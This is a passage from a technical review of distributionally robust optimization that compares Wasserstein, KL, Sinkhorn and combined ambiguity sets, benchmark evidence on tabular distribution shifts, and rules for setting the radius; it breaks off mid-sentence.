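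Wang and colleagues argue that a continuous worst-case distribution is more realistic than the worst case in a Wasserstein ball, which is concentrated on a handful of points. This is a weak reason to change the uncertainty set, because the Wasserstein ball already contains continuous distributions, and a bound on the loss under its discrete worst case also holds for them.

The stronger argument for combining the two distances is computational. A Sinkhorn learner draws random points around each training example and takes a softmax-type average of their losses, so it never has to find the worst point to move that example to. This works for many losses that make the Wasserstein problem intractable. *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) extends the approach to return the worst-case distribution, which a planner can use for stress tests.

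Wang and colleagues compared Sinkhorn balls with ERM, KL balls and Wasserstein balls, choosing all parameters by five-fold cross-validation and repeating each experiment 200 times. In a newsvendor problem with 10, 30 or 100 observations, Sinkhorn balls gave the best results for all three demand distributions tested, while KL balls sometimes did worse than ERM. Sinkhorn balls also did best in portfolio problems with up to 100 assets. In image classification, error rates rose more slowly with Sinkhorn balls as attacks or noise grew stronger.

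Demand and returns were continuous in these simulations, which favours any method that blurs the data. The three benchmarks did not include ERM on the blurred data, which would have shown how much of the gain came from blurring alone. None of the tests changed the mix of cases, so they provide little evidence about joint shifts.

### A KL term against improbable extremes

Shen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*, plan wind, solar and storage capacity for power grids. They object that a Wasserstein ball limits how much mass moves and how far, but not how many times likelier a rare event becomes. In their small example, electricity demand is 1, 1.5, 2 or 4, with probabilities of 35, 34, 30 and 1 per cent. A 1-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.15 allows 7.5 per cent of the mass to move from 2 to 4, which raises the probability of the extreme from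 1 to 8.5 per cent. They replace the distance with

$$(1-\beta)\,W_1(Q,P)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

With β = 0.97, the reported worst case gives the extreme a probability of 4.79 per cent. By this formula, however, that distribution is only about 0.04 from the data. At the original radius of 0.15, the combined set would allow the extreme a probability of about 10 per cent, more than the Wasserstein ball allows. The improvement in the example therefore depends on a smaller radius as well as the KL term.

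The KL term also limits the set to reweightings of the observed scenarios, as in a KL ball, so the transport term only affects which reweightings are included. In the example, the grid can supply 2 units, and each unit of shortage costs the same. Raising every demand of 2 to 2.5 would therefore cost the planner as much as the move to 4, without making extreme demand more likely. A full Wasserstein ball protects against this ordinary error in demand, but the combined set excludes it.

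The main experiment used ten years of hourly wind, solar and demand data, with separate periods for training and testing. To set each radius, Shen and colleagues drew repeated samples from the training distribution and chose the distance that 95 per cent of them fell within. The table gives the results for a grid with five connection points, with monetary values in millions of yuan a day.

| Result | Wasserstein ball | With KL term, β = 0.97 |
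|---|---|---|
| Worst-case probability of the extreme day (2.2% in the data) | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Storage capacity (MWh) | 55.5 | 27.7 |
| Worst-case total cost | 0.832 | 0.717 |
| Cost on normal test days | 0.160 | 0.146 |
| Unmet demand on extreme test days (MWh a day) | 166.4 | 165.2 |

The two plans face different worst cases, so the 14 per cent fall in worst-case cost is not a saving. The test results are better evidence because they show that, with half the storage, the new plan cost 8.5 per cent less on normal days and left no more demand unmet on extreme ones. On a grid with 118 connection points, the KL term cut the amplification of the extreme day from 22 times to 4.5 times but raised the solution time from 22 to 60 minutes. Shen and colleagues report no test costs for this larger grid.

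The benchmarks did not include a KL ball. As β approaches 1, the combined set becomes a KL ball and the worst-case probability of the extreme day falls further, to 3.6 per cent, so a KL ball alone would have reduced that probability more than the combined set did. The experiment supports adding a KL term to a Wasserstein ball for this grid, but it does not show whether the transport term still helps once the KL term is added.

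### Distributions from a diffusion model

Wen, Fan and Yang (2026) reject both balls in *3D-Learning*. They argue that KL balls exclude test data with outcomes absent from the training data. They also argue that Wasserstein problems are usually intractable for neural networks, and that the available approximations can be too conservative. They replace the ball with distributions from a diffusion model, which learns to generate realistic data by removing random noise step by step.

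The adversary adjusts the diffusion model's parameters to generate data on which the predictor does badly, while keeping the model's denoising error on the training data below a budget. Under technical conditions, this budget limits the reverse KL divergence up to some added constants, so the generated data can include new outcomes. The predictor then trains on the generated data, and the two steps repeat.

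Wen and colleagues tested the method on reserving computing capacity for language models. They trained on 751 sequences of requests to a conversation service in 2023 and tested on seven data sets, some from 2024 or from a coding service. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result, as a share of that result.

| Training method | Average regret | Highest regret on any test set |
|---|---|---|
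| Diffusion-based set | 0.164 | 0.314 |
| KL ball | 0.261 | 0.507 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.335 | 0.689 |
| No robustness | 0.363 | 0.683 |

These are real shifts, and the margins are large. But the comparison did not include ordinary training on data from an unadjusted diffusion model, so the gain may come partly from more varied data. The search for the worst distribution is also approximate and adjusts only the last 10 of the diffusion model's 500 steps, so the loss it finds is not an upper limit on the loss over the set.

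The budget still needs tuning, since regret was lowest near 0.03 and rose on either side. Because the constants are unknown, 0.03 doesn't correspond to any particular divergence. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead uses a Sinkhorn radius with a generative model. Its comparison of Sinkhorn and Wasserstein distances between two sets of M generated points has an error term of η log M, or about 6.9η for 1,000 points, so η must be small compared with the radius.

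### The price of a second parameter

Five-fold cross-validation over ten radii requires training 50 models. Trying ten values of κ or η at each radius raises the total to 500. Cross-validation on the old data also can't measure how much the mix or the measurements will change, so it may select a setting that suits sampling error but fails under the shift.

Another difficulty is that the uncertainty set depends on the units of measurement. If Shen and colleagues measured demand in kilowatts instead of megawatts, every transport cost would grow a thousandfold while the KL divergence stayed the same. The planner would have to change both β and the radius to keep the same set.

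Adding a second parameter may not require KL. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, make Wasserstein sets less conservative by giving each region of the data its own transport budget. They compare their sets with Wasserstein balls at radii that cover the true distribution equally often, so that a set doesn't look better just because it is smaller. KL balls can't be matched this way when the data are continuous. It would be fairer to compare all the sets at radii that raise the average loss on unshifted data by the same amount.

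The clinic could then test the models on three populations: one with more older patients, one with shifted blood tests, and one with both. Every method should get the same number of tuning runs, and the clinic should fix all parameters before it sees these populations. Fixing them first matters because the transport-regularised set has both pure balls as limits, so some setting chosen in hindsight will always do at least about as well as the better ball. The extra parameter is worth adding if, over repeated samples, the combined set clearly beats both balls on the third population and does at most slightly worse than the better ball on the other two.

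## The case that the choice of ball matters little

The cases for Wasserstein balls, KL balls and combined sets all rest on the assumption that the ambiguity set largely determines how a model performs after the data distribution shifts. Experiments on tabular data cast doubt on this. Researchers trained thousands of models on data from one place, tested them on data from another, and found that the type of model, its tuning and the variables in the data affected performance more than the choice of ball.

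### Real shifts in tabular data

Tabular data have one record per row and one variable per column, as in a census file. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) pointed out that such data are widely used but few benchmarks covered shifts in them. It supplied 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a shift, from fields such as finance, education and healthcare.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, asked what kind of shift such data contain. They compared 22 methods, each with 200 settings, on US census records, road accidents and taxi rides. The methods included neural networks, robust training and tree ensembles, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees.

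To find the cause of each fall in accuracy, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). Let R_P(x) be a model's average loss at inputs x in the source data and R_Q(x) its average loss at the same inputs in the target. A comparison makes sense only where both places have data, so the method builds a shared distribution S, whose density is proportional to pq/(p + q) if p and q are the two input densities. The change in loss then has three parts:

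$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{X\text{ shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{Y|X\text{ shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{X\text{ shift}}$$

Suppose the clinic uses Model A at its new branch, where 30 per cent of patients are over 65. Its loss on older patients stays at 0.60, but its loss on younger ones rises from 0.10 to 0.20 because the same test results now go with different outcomes. The overall loss rises from 0.15 to 0.32. The shared distribution has 16 per cent older patients, and the three parts of the increase are 0.030, 0.084 and 0.056. The second part, about half of the increase, comes from the Y|X shift, and the other two come from the change in the mix of patients.

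The next table gives the split for eight shifts. The last column shows how well a model's accuracy in the source predicted its accuracy in the target, on a scale from 0 to 1 (the R² of a straight-line fit).

| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to Y\|X | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income, California → South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
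| Moving house, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by changing the age mix within California, because almost none of the natural shifts was mainly an X shift. Across all their data, accuracy fell by more than eight points in 169 source–target pairs, and in 87 per cent of these pairs the Y|X shift caused over half of the fall.

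The low R² values mean that results on source data are a poor guide to choosing a ball. Between California and Oregon, a model's source accuracy barely predicted its target accuracy. Method rankings also changed from one shift to the next. Tree ensembles were competitive throughout but still lost a lot of accuracy, and the results of robust methods varied widely with their settings.

Liu and colleagues later expanded the study as *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. The August 2025 version covers eight datasets, 172 source–target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and the model class and tuning had more effect than the ambiguity set or its radius.

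Hongseok Namkoong, a member of this team, had earlier worked with Duchi to make the case for divergence balls. His *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* describes an analysis of 10,000 robust models that differed in the type of model, the distance, the radius and the validation method. The type of model mattered most, and trees performed far better than the others. The effect of the ambiguity set varied with the outcome the model had to predict. Robust training was unreliable even when models were judged by their accuracy in the worst state, which is closer to what robust training aims to improve.

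### Why Y|X shifts defeat both balls

A ball can contain a shift without helping the learner prepare for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that graduates in office jobs make up 20 per cent of the records in California, and that 80 per cent of these graduates earn over $50,000. In Puerto Rico, only 30 per cent of such graduates earn that much, and nothing else differs. One classifier predicts a high income for these graduates and another predicts a low one. Both misclassify 10 per cent of everybody else.

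The KL divergence of Puerto Rico from California is 0.2 × [0.3 log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.2)], or about 0.117, so a KL ball of radius 0.12 contains the shift. A 1-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 also contains it if flipping an outcome counts as a distance of 1, because half of the graduates' outcomes, or 10 per cent of all outcomes, need to flip. The table shows the error rates, and in its Wasserstein column the adversary may flip outcomes but not move inputs.

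| Prediction for the graduates | California | Puerto Rico | KL worst case | Wasserstein worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 12% | 22% | 30% | 22% |
| Low income | 24% | 14% | 47% | 34% |

Both robust learners choose the first classifier, as ERM would, although the second is better in Puerto Rico. Their guarantees hold, since the first classifier's error rate there, 22 per cent, doesn't exceed either worst case. But each worst case is taken over shifts that could affect anyone in the population, so the second classifier, which makes more errors in California, also has the higher worst-case error. Nothing in the Californian data indicates that the graduates are the people whose outcomes will change.

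If an adversary could also move inputs, how close people lie to the decision boundary could change the choice, but the adversary would still have no reason to pick out these graduates. If outcomes were not allowed to change, the Wasserstein ball would exclude Puerto Rico altogether.

A model can be more cautious when it forecasts probabilities than when it predicts yes or no. It could give the graduates a probability near one half and avoid a very large loss in either place. This is consistent with Duchi and Namkoong's simulation of large changes in the labelling rule, where caution helped. However, the forecast for Californians would be vaguer.

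Evidence from real states also suggests that the choice of ball matters little. Namkoong reports that the worst-case distributions from robust training did not match the actual target states. When the team trained tree ensembles on the worst case from a KL ball to predict public health insurance, accuracy in the worst of 50 target states improved, but accuracy across the target states fell a lot. A learner who cares only about the worst state might accept that loss in exchange for the KL ball's gain, which an average over states hides.

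Liu and colleagues had more success by changing the data. They suspected that Y|X shifts in tabular data often come from unrecorded variables. They searched for the people most affected by the shift from California to Puerto Rico and identified graduates working long hours in fields such as management, law and education, where language matters. Adding each person's ability to speak English to the data left accuracy in California almost unchanged, at 81.8 per cent, but raised it in Puerto Rico from 71.4 to 79.7 per cent, reducing the gap from 10.3 points to 2.1.

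In principle, a KL ball can represent this kind of shift without the extra column, by giving more weight to Californians with little English. But the ball would then also include similar shifts toward every other group of the same size, whereas the English variable identifies the people affected.

### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

The choice of the Californian classifier follows from a general result. Hu and Hong had proved for KL balls that the classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest worst-case error rate. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves this for φ-divergence balls in general and extends the result to the losses used to train classifiers.

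Take a classifier with error rate e. The adversary gains nothing by treating two errors differently, so it raises their total weight from e to some r, subject to

$$e\,\phi\!\left(\frac{r}{e}\right)+(1-e)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{1-r}{1-e}\right)\le\rho$$

The worst-case error rate is the highest permitted r. It depends on the classifier only through e and rises with e until it reaches 1. With a KL ball of radius 0.5, an error rate of 10 per cent becomes about 49 per cent in the worst case, and one of 15 per cent becomes about 59 per cent. The ranking of classifiers never changes, except that those whose worst-case rate reaches 1 are tied. At this radius, that happens once the error rate reaches 61 per cent.

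Classifiers are rarely trained on the error rate, because it jumps as predictions change. They are trained on smoother losses, such as the logistic loss or cross-entropy. These are "classification-calibrated", meaning that minimising them with unlimited data and a flexible enough model gives the classifier with the fewest errors. The results of Hu and colleagues differ in their assumptions.

| Loss | Conditions | Result |
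|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Any data and model; worst-case error below 1 | Robust and ordinary error rank classifiers identically |
| Calibrated, treating all classes alike | Known training distribution; every function allowed; φ differentiable | A robust solution predicts the most likely class under the training distribution |
| Differentiable, with one score per record | Finite data; any model differentiable in its parameters | A robust solution is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss |

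The example of the graduates shows why the result for calibrated losses holds. Suppose a robust model predicted low incomes for them. High earners would then have the larger losses, and the adversary would give them at least as much weight per record as the low earners. High earners would therefore carry at least 80 per cent of the graduates' weight, so the model could lower its worst-case loss by predicting high incomes instead. Robust training may make the model less confident, but it can't make it predict low incomes for the graduates.

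A loss is "steeper" if its slope is the original slope multiplied by a factor that never falls as the loss grows. In a KL ball this factor is exp(ℓ/λ), which at λ = 1 turns the logistic loss into the exponential loss. Under the logistic loss, a record five units on the wrong side of the boundary affects the fit about twice as strongly as a record on the boundary. Under the exponential loss, it affects the fit about 148 times as strongly. With finite data, a single wrong label can therefore distort the classifier, even though both losses lead to the same predictions in the long run.

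Robust training can still be useful despite these theorems. A linear model can't fit every pattern, so a steeper loss can change which people it misclassifies, and one group may gain even if the overall error rate rises. In regression, the training loss is usually also the loss that matters in use, and robust training does protect against reweighting, although Hu and colleagues warn that outliers can dominate it.

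The theorems also do not cover Wasserstein balls that allow inputs to move. Under these balls, two classifiers with equal error rates can have different worst-case error rates, because one may place its boundary closer to the data. For classification, the theorems therefore give a reason to expect little difference between KL and chi-square balls, but not between KL and Wasserstein balls.

### Reweighting groups

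Hu and colleagues blame the adversary's freedom to weight every record separately. They propose that the user sort the training data into groups whose records all share one weight. The groups might be outcome classes, disease subtypes or data collection sites. The KL constraint then applies to the groups' shares of the total weight, and exponential tilting acts on each group's average loss.

They tested linear classifiers with a KL radius of 0.5 on eight datasets, some with two groupings, for a total of 12 comparisons. They measured the worst-case error rate when only group shares could change. Ordinary KL training did better than ERM in two comparisons, tied in one and did worse in nine. Group weighting did better than ERM in 11 and about the same in the other. On the Adult census data, with the two income classes as groups, the worst-case error rate was 30.4 per cent for both ERM and ordinary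 KL training, and 19.1 per cent with group weights. Group weights raised the error rate without any shift from 15.3 to 18.7 per cent.

The measure favours the group method, which was trained for exactly this kind of shift. The user must also know the right groups. But the experiment separates the choice of distance from the choice of which changes the set allows, and the tabular benchmarks tend to merge the two. Both robust methods used KL, and their results differed greatly because their sets allowed different changes.

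Namkoong likewise proposes building ambiguity sets from observed shifts. In an income task with a shift in age, the team let robust methods, including a Wasserstein one, change only the variables that differed most between age groups. Performance depended heavily on which variables they chose.

### KL, chi-square and CVaR beside boosted trees

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) is a more recent comparison under subgroup shift, where KL balls should perform best. It studies networks, such as the widely used TabPFN, that are pretrained on many tables and predict the label of a new record from labelled examples supplied with it.

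Each attribute, such as sex, defines four groups, one for each combination of its two values with the two outcomes. Mean accuracy is the average of the four groups' accuracies, weighted equally, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four. The table gives both measures, averaged over attributes, for five benchmark datasets and for census income data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan.

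| Method | Five benchmarks | Income, same state | Income, another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, neural network | 72.1 / 44.7 | 77.9 / 63.7 | 77.2 / 62.6 |
| XGBoost, boosted trees | 72.9 / 46.0 | 79.1 / 66.1 | 78.2 / 64.3 |
| KL ball | 69.0 / 43.2 | 76.7 / 65.0 | 74.8 / 61.2 |
| Chi-square ball | 70.0 / 47.8 | 75.9 / 65.0 | 73.4 / 60.9 |
| CVaR | 69.1 / 45.6 | 76.1 / 66.4 | 73.6 / 60.9 |
| TabPFN, no adaptation | 73.8 / 47.9 | 79.6 / 66.8 | 78.2 / 64.2 |
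| TabPFN, estimated groups | 79.3 / 72.6 | 79.2 / 71.1 | 78.5 / 68.3 |

Within a state, all three reweighting sets raised worst-group accuracy by one to three points over ERM and lowered mean accuracy by one to two points. In tests on another state, they lowered both. This fits the earlier finding that income shifts between states are largely Y|X shifts. XGBoost, without any robust training, beat the KL and chi-square balls on both measures in both settings.

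The averages hide large differences between the five benchmarks. The next table gives the change from ERM in worst-group accuracy, with the change in mean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset and outcome | KL ball | Chi-square ball | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, high income | +3.9 (+0.9) | +4.8 (−1.6) | +3.7 (−1.5) |
| Bank, client opens a deposit | −2.1 (−1.9) | −2.0 (−1.0) | −3.3 (−2.9) |
| Default, missed card payment | −9.1 (−4.7) | +5.6 (−1.7) | +6.1 (−1.3) |
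| Shoppers, visit ends in a purchase | +9.6 (+3.1) | +2.3 (+0.5) | +1.2 (+0.2) |
| Taxi, ride over 30 minutes | −9.4 (−13.0) | +5.1 (−7.0) | −2.9 (−9.7) |

The chi-square ball helped the worst group on four datasets, CVaR on three and KL on two. The gap of almost 15 points between KL and chi-square on the Default data is strong evidence against the view that the choice doesn't matter. But some of the variation is noise. Each figure averages only three runs, and on the Taxi data the standard deviation of KL's worst-group accuracy was 24 points. Kim and colleagues also took the KL, chi-square and CVaR results from a 2025 study by Tong and colleagues and ran ERM and XGBoost themselves, so differences of a point or two mean little.

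Their own test of a chi-square ball, which they used to adapt TabPFN, was more discouraging. Each of the four nonzero radii they tried lowered worst-group accuracy on the five benchmarks, from 47.3 per cent to between 37.1 and 47.2 per cent.

Grouping the records first had a much larger effect. The method in the last row of the accuracy table sorts the records of each outcome class into two clusters, then trains against the worst mixture of the clusters, adjusting only 0.016 per cent of TabPFN's parameters. Its worst-group accuracy on the five benchmarks was 72.6 per cent. Ordinary training of the same parameters gave 47.3 per cent, so the robust objective accounts for the difference. A neural network trained against the worst of the true groups reached 71.8 per cent, compared with 44.7 per cent for the same design under ERM.

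The type of model mattered far less on these benchmarks than in Namkoong's analysis. Replacing a neural network with XGBoost or TabPFN raised worst-group accuracy by at most about three points, while using the right groups raised it by about 25. The choice of ambiguity set clearly can matter a lot, though the choice among balls may matter little in some of these tasks.

Wrong groups can also lower accuracy. On the move from Massachusetts to Michigan, the method with estimated groups lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.9 to 66.4 per cent, whereas true groups raised it to 76.4. Using eight clusters per class instead of two lowered worst-group accuracy on the five benchmarks from 72.6 to 61.4 per cent. This fits the argument that an adversary with too much freedom is less useful, although the income data within states showed no such decline.

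The study has only a little evidence on Wasserstein balls. A second version of the method lets each input move up to a fixed distance in the model's internal representation, which corresponds to an ∞-Wasserstein ball. This version also varies the mixture of several predictive models. On the Adult data, raising the distance from 0 to 1 changed worst-group accuracy on the validation data by less than 0.1 points. The groups in this test differed in their shares, and the inputs had no added errors, so the Wasserstein part had little to protect against.

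### Shifts outside the benchmarks

The comparisons above measure protection only against the shifts they included, and none of them added a calibration error to a sensor or altered inputs on purpose. A Wasserstein ball has its clearest advantage against these kinds of changes. They are a common test for images and language models, so results there may differ from those for census records.

Even for ordinary tabular data, studies cover a narrow range of shifts. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) notes that the shifts in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* are mainly between domains, although industrial data often change over time. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) report in *TabFSBench* that researchers have paid little attention to feature shifts, in which the available columns change. Three of the five datasets in the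 2023 study by Liu and colleagues come from the same US census survey.

The figure of 87 per cent is also limited to pairs in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. It therefore excludes pairs of populations that differ greatly in their inputs but show little loss of accuracy. The figure shows what usually accounts for a severe loss of accuracy, not how common Y|X shifts are in general.

Large benchmarks also provide little evidence about sampling error. The Californian income model trained on 20,000 records, while the gains from Wasserstein balls in portfolio and inventory problems were clearest with tens or hundreds of data points. Almost all of these studies measure classification accuracy, for which theory predicts the least benefit from reweighting. A hospital that forecasts costs or demand for beds cares about the size of its errors, and a comparison using losses that depend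 on error size could rank the methods differently.

*DRO* (2025), a software library, makes fairer comparisons easier to run. It supports 79 combinations of robust formulation and model type, including Wasserstein and φ-divergence sets, so an experimenter can hold the model fixed and change only the ball. The experimenter can then add the sensor errors and small samples that the existing benchmarks leave out.

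## Whether a radius can be set on principle

Any comparison of Wasserstein and KL balls depends on their radii. When the goal is to guard against sampling error, statistical theory gives an explicit radius for KL balls and a rate at which the radius of Wasserstein balls should shrink as the sample grows. The training data alone can't determine a radius that guards against distribution shift, because they don't show how far the next population will be from them.

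### Sampling error and the KL radius

The average loss of a fixed model on n records has a standard error of √(Var(ℓ)/n). The usual 95 per cent interval for the expected loss extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average. By the small-radius formula, the worst case over a KL ball lies √(2ρ Var(ℓ)) above the average. The two margins are equal when

$$\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}{n}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\rho=\frac{1.96^2}{2n}=\frac{\chi^2_{1,\,0.95}}{2n}\approx\frac{1.92}{n}$$

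The square of a standard normal variable is below χ²₁,₀.₉₅ = 3.84 with 95 per cent probability. The variance cancels, so the learner doesn't have to estimate it. At n = 1,000, the radius is 0.0019.

Suppose 1,000 records take the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 equally often, and the loss equals the value. The standard error is 0.1, and the usual interval runs from 3.80 to 4.20. The lowest and highest means in the KL ball are 3.81 and 4.20.

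Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, prove that the rule works for every φ-divergence that is smooth near 1, once the radius is adjusted for the curvature of φ. For the chi-square ball, the radius is 3.84/n. The loss needs only a finite variance, and the records may depend on each other over time if the dependence fades quickly. The same radius gives an interval for the lowest expected loss that any model in the class can reach, provided only one model reaches it. If losses can't be negative, the lower end of this interval can't be negative either, whereas the usual formula can give a negative one.

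The number of variables in the data does not appear in the rule, because the ball has to bound only a single number, the expected loss. Each record contributes one loss to that average, whether it has three inputs or 3,000.

*Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) includes an example in which the ball must contain the whole distribution instead. A vendor orders 30 units and faces a random demand with k possible values. Covering all k probabilities requires a χ² quantile with k − 1 degrees of freedom, because k − 1 of the probabilities can vary freely. Lam drew 30 demands, computed the lowest and highest mean cost over a reverse-KL ball restricted to the observed values, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows how often the resulting interval contained the true mean cost.

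| Possible demands | Radius that covers the distribution | Success rate with that radius | Success rate with radius 3.84/(2n) = 0.064 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.158 | 99.6% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 0.282 | 100% | 94.4% |
| 15 | 0.395 | 100% | 95.4% |

The target was 95 per cent, so the covering balls were much too cautious. With 15 possible demands, their intervals were about two and a half times as wide as necessary. Lam also tried continuous demand, where the ball has zero probability of containing the true distribution. The smaller radius still succeeded in 91.9 per cent of trials with 20 records and 94.4 per cent with 80.

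These intervals are for a fixed decision. A learner who picks the best of many models needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. Lam proves that the radius then becomes q/(2n), where q is the 95 per cent quantile of the largest of many correlated χ² variables, one per model. If 100 candidates had independent sampling errors, q would be about 12.1, and the radius at n = 1,000 would rise from 0.0019 to 0.0060. Candidates with similar losses have similar errors and need a smaller increase. The radius therefore depends on the flexibility of the model, but not directly on the dimension of the data. The proof also requires the class of models to be simple enough for the central limit theorem to hold across all of it, which may not be true of large neural networks.

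### Sampling error and the Wasserstein radius

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive their guarantee from a ball that contains the true distribution, and this ball must have a large radius when the data have many dimensions. If n records are scattered uniformly at random over a d-dimensional unit cube, each record's equal share of the cube is a region of volume 1/n, which is about n^(−1/d) wide. A transport plan must spread each record's mass over such a region to turn the sample into the uniform distribution, so the Wasserstein distance can't shrink faster than this width. In one or two dimensions, ordinary sampling error is at least as large as this width, and the distance falls roughly like 1/√n.

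In ten dimensions, halving n^(−1/10) takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data. With 1,000 records, at least half of the cube lies more than 0.42 from every record, so the 2-Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution is at least 0.30. Lowering this bound to 0.15 takes about a million records. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), the n^(−1/10) rate is essentially the best possible for a ball that must contain the true distribution, but a much smaller radius is often enough to guarantee a bound on the expected loss.

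The covering rule also contains unknown constants. Rahimian and Mehrotra restate it, for large n and d other than 2, as

$$\varepsilon=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)}$$

where β is the permitted probability of failure, and c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on how heavy the tails of the true distribution are. Rahimian and Mehrotra consider such rules impractical, because the ball may be far too large even when someone can work out the constants.

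Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, require only that the ball contain some distribution for which the true parameters are optimal, which is a weaker condition than coverage. If a model predicts one number for everybody under squared loss, the best prediction is the mean, so the ball must contain a distribution with the true mean. The closest such distribution is the sample shifted by the error in its mean, and its 2-Wasserstein distance from the sample equals the size of that error. For the 1,000 records above, the error stays below 0.196 in about 95 per cent of samples, so the radius is 0.196. If each record has ten independent coordinates with the same variance, the radius rises to 0.43, but four times as much data still halves it.

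For linear regression with squared loss, Blanchet and colleagues show that a ball in which only the inputs can move gives the square-root LASSO. This established method minimises the root-mean-square error plus a multiple of the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the multiple equals the radius. At 95 per cent confidence, their rule for d inputs is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\pi}{\pi-2}\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-0.025/d)}{\sqrt n}$$

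where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With 1,000 records, the radius is 0.24 for 10 inputs and 0.35 for 1,000 inputs. In tests on simulated and real data, this radius performed about as well as one chosen by cross-validation, without the repeated fitting. Other kinds of model need their own derivations.

A limit on the expected loss doesn't need coverage either. For p = 2, the Wasserstein penalty is approximately ε times the root-mean-square slope of the loss, and the limit holds when this penalty exceeds the sampling error of the average loss. For the uniform distribution on the cube, the standard deviation of a smooth loss is at most 1/π times its root-mean-square slope, in any number of dimensions. For a fixed loss and a large sample, a radius of 1.64/(π√n) therefore gives a one-sided 95 per cent limit. At n = 1,000 this radius is 0.017, while covering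 the distribution in ten dimensions takes a radius of at least 0.30.

In *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Rui Gao uses the link between sampling error and the variation of the loss to prove a guarantee for finite samples and general losses. The radius is again of order 1/√n, but the bound includes error terms that disappear only as the radius goes to zero. In *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) remove these terms. They prove that, with high probability, the worst-case loss is at least the true expected loss for every model in the class. Their result requires a radius between a lower limit of order 1/√n and an upper limit that hardly depends on n.

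The upper limit is about half of a critical radius, at which the adversary can move all the probability mass to the points where some model's loss is highest, so that model's worst-case loss no longer depends on the data. The proof assumes bounded data and smooth losses whose average squared slope stays above zero. It doesn't apply to the error rate, because a loss that counts errors is flat except where it jumps.

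*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) extends the exact guarantees without restrictive assumptions on the ground cost or the class of losses, and emphasises that users gain freedom in choosing the radius. This freedom is a drawback for a learner who wants a rule, because a guarantee that holds over a wide range of radii doesn't determine which one to use.

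Duchi and colleagues contrast the 1/√n rate of divergence balls with the n^(−1/d) rate of Wasserstein balls. This difference disappears when both balls are used only to bound the expected loss, since each then adds a margin of order 1/√n. The KL radius itself shrinks like 1/n because the KL penalty depends on its square root. KL balls still have a practical advantage. For a fixed model, a learner can look up the constant in the KL radius, 1.92, before seeing any data, whereas the constant in a Wasserstein radius generally depends on the unknown distribution.

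### A radius that should not shrink

A radius that shrinks as records accumulate loses its protection against shifts such as the clinic's move to the retirement town. At n = 1,000, the KL radius of 0.0019 allows a group's share to rise only from 10 to 11.9 per cent. To include a population made up entirely of any one such group, the radius must be 2.3 at every sample size, which is about 1,200 times the radius at n = 1,000.

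Likewise, a Wasserstein ball needs a radius of at least 2 to cover the new laboratory's two-unit error, however many old records the clinic has. Birrell and Shen sort earlier theory by whether the radius shrinks as the training set grows or stays fixed. A shrinking radius suits work on overfitting, while a fixed radius suits adversarial training, because more training data doesn't make an attacker weaker.

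One Wasserstein radius can account for both sampling error and distribution shift. Azizian and colleagues show that the worst-case loss over a ball of radius ε around the sample bounds the expected loss under every distribution within √(ε(ε − εₙ)) of the one that generated the data, where εₙ is of order 1/√n. If εₙ is 0.1, a radius of 0.5 protects against shifts of up to about 0.45, so allowing for sampling error uses about a tenth of the radius.

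### Why one radius cannot be converted into the other

A learner who has a KL radius might hope to calculate the matching Wasserstein radius. If no two possible outcomes are more than D apart, then

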